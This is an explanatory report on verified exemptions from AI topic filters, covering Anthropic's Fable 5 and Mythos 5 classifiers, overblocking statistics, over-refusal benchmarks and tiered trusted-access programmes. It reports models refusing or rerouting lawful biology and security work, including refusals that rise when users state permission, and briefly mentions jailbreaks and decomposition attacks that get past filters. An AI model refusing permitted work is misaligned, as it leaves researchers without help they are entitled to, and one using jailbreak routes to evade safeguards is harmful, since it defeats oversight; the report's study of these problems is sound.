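# Verified exemptions from AI content filters that block lawful industries

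## Filters that block a field of work, and the idea of an exemption

Companies that run large AI models use topic filters, which are safeguards that block or reroute a request because of its subject, whoever sends it. These filters cover subjects where expert help could do great damage, such as research biology, chemistry and offensive computer security. Whole lawful industries work in these subjects, and some companies now offer people in those industries a verified exemption, which is permission for a checked person or organisation to use a model with a topic filter narrowed or removed.

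Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a clear example of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. A weaker model answered them instead, even when someone only wanted help reading a lab result. An update on 7 August let most everyday health and classroom questions through, cutting biology-related reroutings by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The update did little for laboratory scientists, whose requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

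The company knew that the launch rule would frustrate biologists. It said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Other companies have faced the same problem. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial projects, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

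### From written rules to a rerouted question

A filter of this kind starts as written rules. For biology, Anthropic wrote rules that separate the content it wants to block from the content it wants to allow. Its staff used them to produce training data, then trained a classifier on that data. The classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and decides whether the filter applies. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to spell out which harmless uses are allowed, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful material and dual-use research, meaning research useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

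The rules for cybersecurity are public in more detail. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's consent), writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
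| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

The boundaries of these filters change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September 2026 the successor model could look for software vulnerabilities for any user, while requests for penetration testing and exploit writing were still routed elsewhere.

The large blocked fraction in the low-risk row comes from what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Any classifier misses some dangerous requests and stops some harmless ones, and its builders can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For Fable 5, they set the boundary so cautiously that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifiers fire on requests the company knows are probably benign.

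Filters block some harmless work partly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into letting blocked material through. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get only a little way past a filter's boundary. If the boundary sits well short of the dangerous material, these jailbreaks expose only harmless material. Anthropic puts an incident from June 2026 in this category. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

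The last step is the fallback. When the classifier fires, the system has a less capable model answer instead of Fable 5 and tells the user. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged security requests to the latest version still went to Opus 4.8 by default, and biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. In its launch announcement Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, which is true for a student but less obviously true for someone who needed the stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Fable 5, reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers fire.

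A researcher who does not know that a filter has acted has no reason to ask for an exemption from it. When users asked about building frontier AI systems, Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give a weakened answer without telling anyone. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers reacted angrily and that Anthropic then switched to the same visible refusal or fallback it used for other subjects.

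### What the text of a request leaves out

In some fields, better rules can't separate good requests from bad ones because the requests are the same. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine will protect against. And the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the toxic components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask a model how to isolate those components, and a skilled poisoner will take care to sound like a pharmacologist.

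Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives a still milder example, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need the answer, but so does anyone trying to alter a virus to evade antibodies. A filter that reads only text has to give both people the same response. Refusing stops the vaccine designer, while answering leaves room for a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a plainly dangerous question into several ordinary ones and collects the answers separately. Users can explain their purpose in the chat, but someone with harmful intent can type the same explanation.

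Anthropic widened its biology rule because of the same difficulty. Its older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. It had tested Mythos 5, the less filtered form of the same model, on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. That skill helps a gene-therapy company, but Anthropic feared it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

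The filter lacks information about the user. Anthropic distinguishes lawful from harmful requests for high-risk security work by who the tester is and whether anyone has authorised the test. It expects to block such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Wybitul proposes a general scheme for giving verified users access. The provider sorts sensitive content into categories and refuses it by default, but users can unlock each category by passing a check, from an identity document for moderate risks to a biosafety certificate for high ones. Wybitul argues that this leaves nobody worse off if the provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused. In that case, blocked users gain an option, and safety need not suffer so long as the checks deter nearly all attackers.

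A credential shows who someone is and perhaps what training they have, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Because the users were scientists, the company would have learned little from checking only their profession.

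### One model, two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's way of granting exemptions depends on its decision at launch to release one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). Fable 5 has the full set of filters and is open to the public. Mythos 5 has filters lifted in some areas, and Anthropic first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the same arrangement holds for the current pair.

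The company can lift filters one subject at a time. Its launch plan for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. It now grants verified exemptions through separate trusted access programmes for security work and the life sciences.

Wybitul considered training a separate model for each level of access and judged it impractical, since a provider might have to maintain dozens of variants. With one set of weights, the provider can instead change the safeguards on an account and later change them back. But Wybitul also notes an advantage of separate models, which is that a model cannot leak knowledge it never acquired. Fable 5, the public version, has everything Mythos 5 has, behind a filter, so its safety depends on how hard that filter is to break.

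### Three causes of a block

From the user's chair most blocks look alike. They have different causes, though, and an exemption does not help equally with each.

One cause is classifier error, in which the classifier blocks a request that the rules allow. This is a false positive in the strict sense. The biology software company LatchBio found a probable example when it ran Fable 5.1 on the same biology benchmark through two different software wrappers. The model refused 49.3% of the time in one and 16.8% in the other. A rule about biology wouldn't explain that gap, so error is the likelier explanation. The remedy is a better classifier, which benefits everyone.

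A filter can also block lawful work because its rule is deliberately wide. When Fable 5 reroutes a virologist's question about a virus, the classifier has worked as intended. Outside testing also showed how wide the launch rule was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. More accurate training cannot help the virologist, because a perfectly accurate classifier would still block the question. The provider has to change the rule for all users or grant an exemption, which suspends the rule for some of them.

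The safety margin falls between a classifier's error and a deliberate rule. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine incident-response and forensic work during his first tests. Anthropic's published categories list incident response as benign, so this was a false positive, but the company had chosen a boundary that made such mistakes common. In its technical report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block, and in the same passage says it has kept a wide margin that will continue to block some benign work. "Overblocking" is the better word for the whole problem because it covers both a classifier's errors and a rule drawn wide on purpose. An exemption can reduce the margin as well as lift the rule, because a provider needs less margin for a user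 it has checked.

The third cause is the model itself. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and that training is in the weights that Fable and Mythos share, so removing a classifier does not remove it. The system card reports very low rates of needless refusal, but for prompts on general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, which differ from the prompts a virology laboratory would send. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns approved security professionals that they may still meet both model refusals and classifier blocks on work their exemption allows. They already have the right permission, so applying for it again will not help.

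### Export control, the older system

Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades in export control, the law that restricts what people may send abroad. It covers weapons, but much of it concerns ordinary industrial goods. It starts from a control list, a published catalogue that describes items by their technical properties. The Australia Group, an informal body of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, lists fermenters of 20 litres and above. Fermenters are tanks for growing microorganisms, and a vaccine factory needs them as much as a weapons programme would.

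A listed item can still be sold, but the exporter may need a licence, which is a government's permission for a particular transaction. Suppose a manufacturer sells a large fermenter to a foreign dealer, who will pass it to a vaccine company. Officials want to know the end user (the vaccine company, which will finally have the tank) and the end use (making vaccine). They may ask for an end-use certificate, a signed statement by the recipient of who will use the item, for what, and with what limits on passing it on. The exporter also has a know-your-customer duty to establish who the buyer is and whether the order makes sense for them. If the tank later turns up in a military laboratory, this is called diversion.

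A licence exception is a published rule that lets a seller supply a controlled item without a licence if the sale meets stated conditions. Some governments also approve recipients as validated end users, who may then receive listed items repeatedly without a licence for each sale.

Export controls are comparable to AI filters because both deal with dual-use items whose buyers are mostly lawful, and because inspecting an item reveals little about how it will be used. Inspecting a fermenter, for example, does not show what someone will grow in it. Regulators therefore list the item and ask about the buyer. Export controls also cover technical knowledge, and in the United States giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Wybitul cites a related system, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the precursors of chemical weapons as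 well as the weapons themselves. Wybitul takes this as evidence that experts can break a dangerous capability into parts and control the parts, but allows that some knowledge may not divide so neatly.

On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon findings, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

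The analogy is imperfect. A promise not to pass on a model's answer is harder to enforce than a promise not to pass on a fermenter, because an inspector can find a fermenter in its building, while an answer can be copied instantly, sent anywhere and never recalled. Controls on software and technical data already have this weakness. Officials can also examine licence applications one at a time, but no human office could judge each of the millions of requests that a popular model receives. An AI exemption therefore has to attach to a user or an account and cover many requests, which makes it more like validated end-user status than a single licence.

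An AI company that hosts its own model can see how the model is used as it happens, while an exporter usually loses sight of goods once they ship. By default, Anthropic requires data from its Mythos models to be retained for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw access when it finds a violation. But the provider cannot see what a user does with an answer in the laboratory, just as the firm that sold a fermenter cannot see what is inside it.

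## What blocking lawful work costs

A topic filter does harm when it leads people to abandon lawful work, delay it or do it less well. AI companies publish how often their filters act, and outside researchers have mostly measured how often models refuse test prompts. Neither number measures lost research, but together they give some idea of who loses most.

### What the published rates count

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic put the fallback rate at less than 5% of sessions. That rate covers all users and all of the model's filters, which applied to security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. It counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with fifty. Most people never ask an AI model about toxins or exploits, which keeps the average low. If biologists ran 20 of every 1,000 sessions, for example, and all 20 triggered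 a fallback, they would add only two percentage points to the rate. Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate below 5% even though its filter interrupted every biologist.

Anthropic expects the effects of another Fable 5 filter, the one on frontier AI research, to be similarly concentrated. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the company as estimating that the filter will affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent about 0.1% of all traffic, the filter would affect roughly 30% of their traffic. AI developers are probably heavy users, which would lower that percentage, but it would still be well above 0.03%.

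The 85% cut in biology fallbacks is hard to interpret because Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August 2026 it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September wording fits the rule change better, since that change did little for laboratory scientists. Anthropic gave no starting number in either description. If the filter had been stopping 100,000 biology requests a day, it would still stop 15,000, and working scientists might be sending most of those.

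The 60% cut in security interventions that came with Fable 5.1 in September has a similar problem. Anthropic's announcement first calls it a 60% reduction in false positives, but later gives a different measure, around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the fall came from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. A request that the old rule blocked and the new one allows no longer counts as an intervention, even if the classifier is no more accurate than before. Programmers benefit either way, but the figure is again an average, and the new permission covers only source code, so requests to find flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus.

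To test the effect on defensive work more directly, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older Opus models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each newer model's safeguards would block. According to the technical report on Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards would block far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but still more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Defenders who use the strongest public model therefore still face more interruptions than they would with a weaker one.

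### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A filter against a rare danger will mostly stop harmless requests, even if its classifier is accurate. This follows from the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful to begin with. Call that share *p*. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of benign requests that it flags by mistake. The harmful share of everything it flags is then

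*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any company's filter. If a classifier screens 1,000,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and it catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the benign ones, it will block an average of 9.5 harmful requests and about 20,000 benign ones, so about one in 2,100 blocked requests is harmful.

| Harmful requests per million | Benign requests flagged | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
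|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | about 20,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10 | 0.3% | about 3,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 320 |
| 100 | 2% | about 20,000 | 95 | 1 in 210 |

The second row applies an 85% cut in mistaken flags to the first. This spares 17,000 people an interruption, but the filter still blocks more than 300 harmless requests for each harmful one. To block equal numbers of each, the classifier could flag no more than about one benign request in 105,000. These counts treat all requests equally, though one dangerous answer could matter more than 20,000 interruptions. Still, a user whose request is blocked is almost certainly harmless, so a provider can't treat a block as much evidence against anyone.

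The mistakes also fall unevenly, because a classifier is more likely to flag a harmless question about viral replication than one about houseplants. If all 20,000 mistaken blocks fell on 50,000 requests from virologists and toxicologists, those scientists would lose 40% of their requests. Exempting the people behind half of those 50,000 requests would prevent about 10,000 blocks, even if the classifier didn't improve.

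### What tests of over-refusal have found

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses harmless or permissible requests. They measure it by giving several models the same set of prompts and counting the refusals. The results vary widely, partly because testers disagree about which requests a model should answer.

In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts that give the same protein-design task with different targets. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human receptor in the first prompt, a tuberculosis protein in the second, and a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents in the third. The wording and length stay comparable, so a difference in refusals should reflect the target. The team ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models and had three other AI models classify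 the answers.

Models outright refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Some prompts concerned dangerous targets, which a provider may well intend to block, but a third concerned ordinary human proteins. The model with the highest refusal rate must therefore have refused more than four-fifths of these harmless prompts.

The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others, although with so few models the plausible range is about 6 to 78. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came more from the service around the model than from the model's own reasoning about each case. If they are right, a verified exemption could remove many of these refusals.

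Refusing more prompts did not mean a model was better at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. The team also scored how well each model separated the two, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts. All five authors work at a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence and ran the tests in May 2026, before Fable 5 existed.

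A second biology test found a much smaller problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with 144 benign scientific questions and 398 requests that a model should refuse. The model Beam responded as expected to 97.2% of the benign questions, failing on about four. The other models tested scored 97.7% to 100%. However, the benchmark applies a policy written for general users, and 149 of the 398 requests on its refusal list concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Refusing one of these counts as correct even when the user is a working scientist. The report acknowledges that a high refusal rate does not show what is lost by refusing legitimate biology requests.

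For security, the best data come from people doing real work under pressure. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was authorised and defensive. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The rates differed sharply by task:

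| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. When students mentioned that they were defenders or had permission, the models refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% otherwise. Part of that gap could arise because people explain themselves more when a request looks suspicious. To check, Campbell and colleagues rephrased the refused prompts that mentioned permission to leave it out, which lowered the refusal rate for all the prompts that had mentioned it from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks. The models are old, and the team detected refusals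 by matching phrases in the answers, so the exact percentages may not hold today. But the finding supports checking permission outside the conversation, since typing a statement of good intent can make an honest user more likely to be refused.

Medical studies report different refusal rates, mostly because they test different things. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. On average the models refused 11.9%, although 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Across the whole group, models that refused more harmless instructions were not reliably safer, but among closely related models with good safety records, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more of them. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions with deliberately altered evidence and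 found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even on potentially hazardous questions.

Counting refusals can also miss failures in which the model still answers. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tested models that check cancer treatment recommendations for hospital panels. A model could respond to every case and still be too cautious, by marking a partly supported recommendation as unsupported instead of sending it to a specialist for review. A fallback can similarly hide a failure, because the user still gets an answer, but one of lower quality.

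### Two users' experiences

Personal accounts show what happens after a filter blocks lawful work, but not how common the problem is, since satisfied users have little reason to write one.

In a thread on OpenAI's user forum called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports that the system blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist, who pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one, could not find a way to apply for an exemption with it. Other researchers in the thread describe an overnight analysis that stopped before a deadline and a finished manuscript that the model would not proofread.

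*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block that caused only a short delay. In April 2026 Helton, a security tester, asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The tool blocked the request as a possible violation of the usage policy, but the error message linked to an application form for a verified exemption. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later, whereas no exemption was available to the virologist.

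A block can do more harm when nobody is watching the work. People can rephrase a question, but an AI agent working through a long task may stop. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some Fable 5 users' sessions halted partway through a task over harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated protein design, one refusal ends the whole sequence of steps, however well the other tools work. They cite an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every task.

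### Trades with no catastrophe to prevent

Anthropic justifies its wide filters on biology and security by the scale of the possible harm. That argument doesn't extend to a gun shop writing product descriptions, a licensed cannabis grower, a betting company or a publisher of adult fiction. A provider that restricts such trades needs other reasons, such as local law, age limits or its own reputation, and would naturally state the restriction in its usage policy. Anthropic says its own policy covers prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk and other specific uses. A business that such a policy rules out may never send a request, and would then be missing from any measured refusal rate.

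For businesses that do send requests, the closest published evidence is Anthropic's test of how often its models refuse appropriate questions on sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when tested directly and 0.34% on the claude.ai website. Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rates of the models compared, at 0.59% directly and 1.54% on the website. These rates are reassuring about the models' training, but Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers that real users face. It also chose which prompts counted as appropriate, and the averages don't show refusal rates for individual trades.

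An older experiment on controlled substances, which is relevant to chemistry as well as the cannabis trade, had very different results. Weidener and colleagues report that Noever and McKee asked four models questions about such substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a model from the French company Mistral tried to answer all of them. Those models are now well out of date, but a lawful business using them could have had most of its questions refused or none, depending on the model.

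### How much a fallback saves

Anthropic's main reply to complaints about overblocking is that a blocked user still gets an answer from a strong model. There is good evidence for this in protein design. For *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic had two models design small proteins that would attach to chosen targets, a common early step in drug development. The models were Opus 4.8, the original fallback for Fable 5, and Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected partners. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs.

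When the models worked on all the targets at once, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs attached to their targets, compared with 26.7% of Mythos Preview's. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, an inflammation protein that is a major drug target, where Mythos Preview failed. The usual rate in the field is 10% to 15%, so a biologist with access only to Opus 4.8, then the fallback, could have done better than usual. Opus 5, which later became the fallback for biology, also did well on routine chemistry. It took 19 minutes to calculate a compound's purity from a laboratory's raw instrument files, and its result of 96.4% was close to the laboratory's own 96.33%.

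The gap may have widened since. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 had a success rate of nearly 50% on 12 targets, but the targets and conditions differed from the earlier experiment, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Blocking also harms some work more than protein design. In blind comparisons at the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic found that its scientists preferred a Mythos model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

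In security, the loss depends heavily on the task. With safeguards off, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in open-source software in 78.7% and 79.4% of attempts, respectively. But when asked to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. That difference would matter to a penetration tester who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Fable 5.1 sends flagged security requests to the older Opus 4.8, and the newer Opus models have their own security filters, so the tester may be blocked again.

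Anthropic came close to measuring the filters' total effect on ordinary programming when it ran Fable 5.1 and the less filtered Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of the tasks, while Fable 5.1, with a fallback for anything its filters caught, completed 55.8%. Opus 5, a cheaper model, completed 52.3%. On this test, the filters took away more than half of Fable's advantage over Opus 5. Fallbacks don't work everywhere. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in which a safeguard intervened.

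### Where blocked users go

Blocked users can also switch to another company's model. If they finish the work there, they lose less research than the filter's block rate suggests. But the filter also prevents less misuse, because malicious users can switch too. The most serious concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and no provider sees what they ask.

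More permissive models are available to users who want to switch. Weidener and colleagues gave models identical biology prompts and found some that refused almost nothing. In the cyber defence competition, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of requests, against 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Campbell and colleagues argue that this gives attackers an advantage, because they can pick any model while defenders often have to use the ones their employers approve. That is a reasonable argument about incentives, but they did not track whether anyone switched.

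There is little direct evidence of customers switching services. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models. His users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. On the OpenAI forum, the Taiwanese virologist describes having to switch to other AI services, and a diabetes researcher plans to go back to Claude, which has its own filters. None of them mentions an open-weight model. These accounts make it plausible that filters drive some customers away, but they don't show that those customers end up with fewer safeguards.

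Routing companies could test whether Anthropic's biology filter drove people away, using records they probably already hold. The filter's August update is a natural experiment because it unblocked health questions but not virology questions. If the filter had been driving people away, they should have brought some of their health questions back to Claude after the update but kept taking their virology questions elsewhere.

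## The exemption programmes that AI companies run

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which are standing schemes for granting verified exemptions. Each company has separate arrangements for computer security and biology. Access has widened quickly, at least in security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its strongest model. By October an individual security researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply to use that model's successors.

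### Project Glasswing, the forerunner

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had comparable models.

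According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners received the model at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover their work, which it expected to include penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws. It invited maintainers of open-source software to apply. Other security professionals would have to wait for a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic mentioned only in a footnote.

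In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that new members had to meet security criteria and that the partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers as priorities for later rounds.

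The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing but covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a free programme with a single level of access. Approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual-use work but not on prohibited uses. Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days, which fits the few days Helton, the security tester, waited.

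Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a successful applicant, says the company had adjusted the account's safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". The programme had only one level at the time, so every successful applicant may have received the same adjustment and the same email, although the wording suggests an exemption tailored to one applicant's work.

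For six months, a security team outside Glasswing could get a weaker model with fewer blocks but could not get Mythos. Anthropic ended this split on 6 October 2026 with three tiers of access, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Each tier includes a Mythos model, and Glasswing's members move into the highest. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) for Mythos 5.2, down from the $25 that Glasswing members were to pay once their credits ran out.

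### Anthropic's three security tiers

Programmers don't need an exemption to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. For anything the filters block, an applicant to the revised Cyber Verification Program has to choose a tier, and Anthropic defines the tiers by the kind of work they allow:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis, the writing of rules that detect attacks, and checks on whether a reported vulnerability is real.
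- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, and research into the most severe techniques.

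Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, because they defend their systems and don't carry out attacks themselves. Running a power grid, for example, doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

**Defense Access** is the only tier open to individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who search for flaws in return for rewards. An individual shows a physical identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. The applicant also describes the work and accepts the programme's terms. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. It must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the secret codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026,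 Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

This tier has no default limit on users. Large customers can assign the exemption to chosen roles or workspaces, but on the Team plan, which is meant for smaller groups, it applies to every user. If a small software company is approved on that plan, its accountant gets the exemption along with its security staff.

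**Red Team Access** is for organisations only, with a limit of 75 users. The organisation must attest to more controls, including background checks, devices under its own control and limits on outbound network traffic. It must also show that it really does offensive security work, and the proof depends on what sort of organisation it is:

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Evidence of a security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least 12 months old; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and either certified testers, public work or a redacted test report |
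| Established security or testing firm | One of: a role in assigning CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm | Registration at least one year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the evidence of a security programme |

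CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and a credit in it names whoever found the flaw. FIRST is an international association of incident response teams.

Some of these routes are harder than others. A firm, even a new one, can meet the evidence requirement with one recent CVE credit in its own name. A consultancy with a single tester and no such credit or accreditation cannot qualify, however experienced the tester, because the route for smaller firms requires two certified people. The tester can still apply as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. Anthropic also warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

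Every administrator of the organisation's account counts towards the limit of 75, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. With 70 testers and six administrators who are not testers, the total would be 76 and all the testers would lose their exemption. The organisation can add people later without applying again, but only from the team it named in its first application.

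**Specialized Access** is limited to 25 users. Applicants must show they are authorised to test such systems and list the activities they can't carry out under Red Team Access. They also need a single company-wide login and devices with malware protection that the company manages centrally. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Glasswing's members now belong to this tier. If the ordinary limit applies to them and each holds one approval, about 200 organisations can together give at most 5,000 people the least restricted access. Most of the security staff at a company like Microsoft would then have to work under one of the lower tiers.

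### What stays blocked, and how long approval takes

In every tier, Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The ban on denial-of-service attacks also blocks some lawful work, since companies hire testers to check whether a website can survive a flood of traffic.

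The programme changes only the security safeguards. The biology filter would still apply to a penetration tester at a vaccine company who asked about the vaccine.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though it says heavy demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends mainly for those whose circumstances have changed or who have stronger evidence.

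After approval, an administrator in a larger organisation has to assign the exemption to the right people. If the team forgets this, the filters will still block its work. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos.

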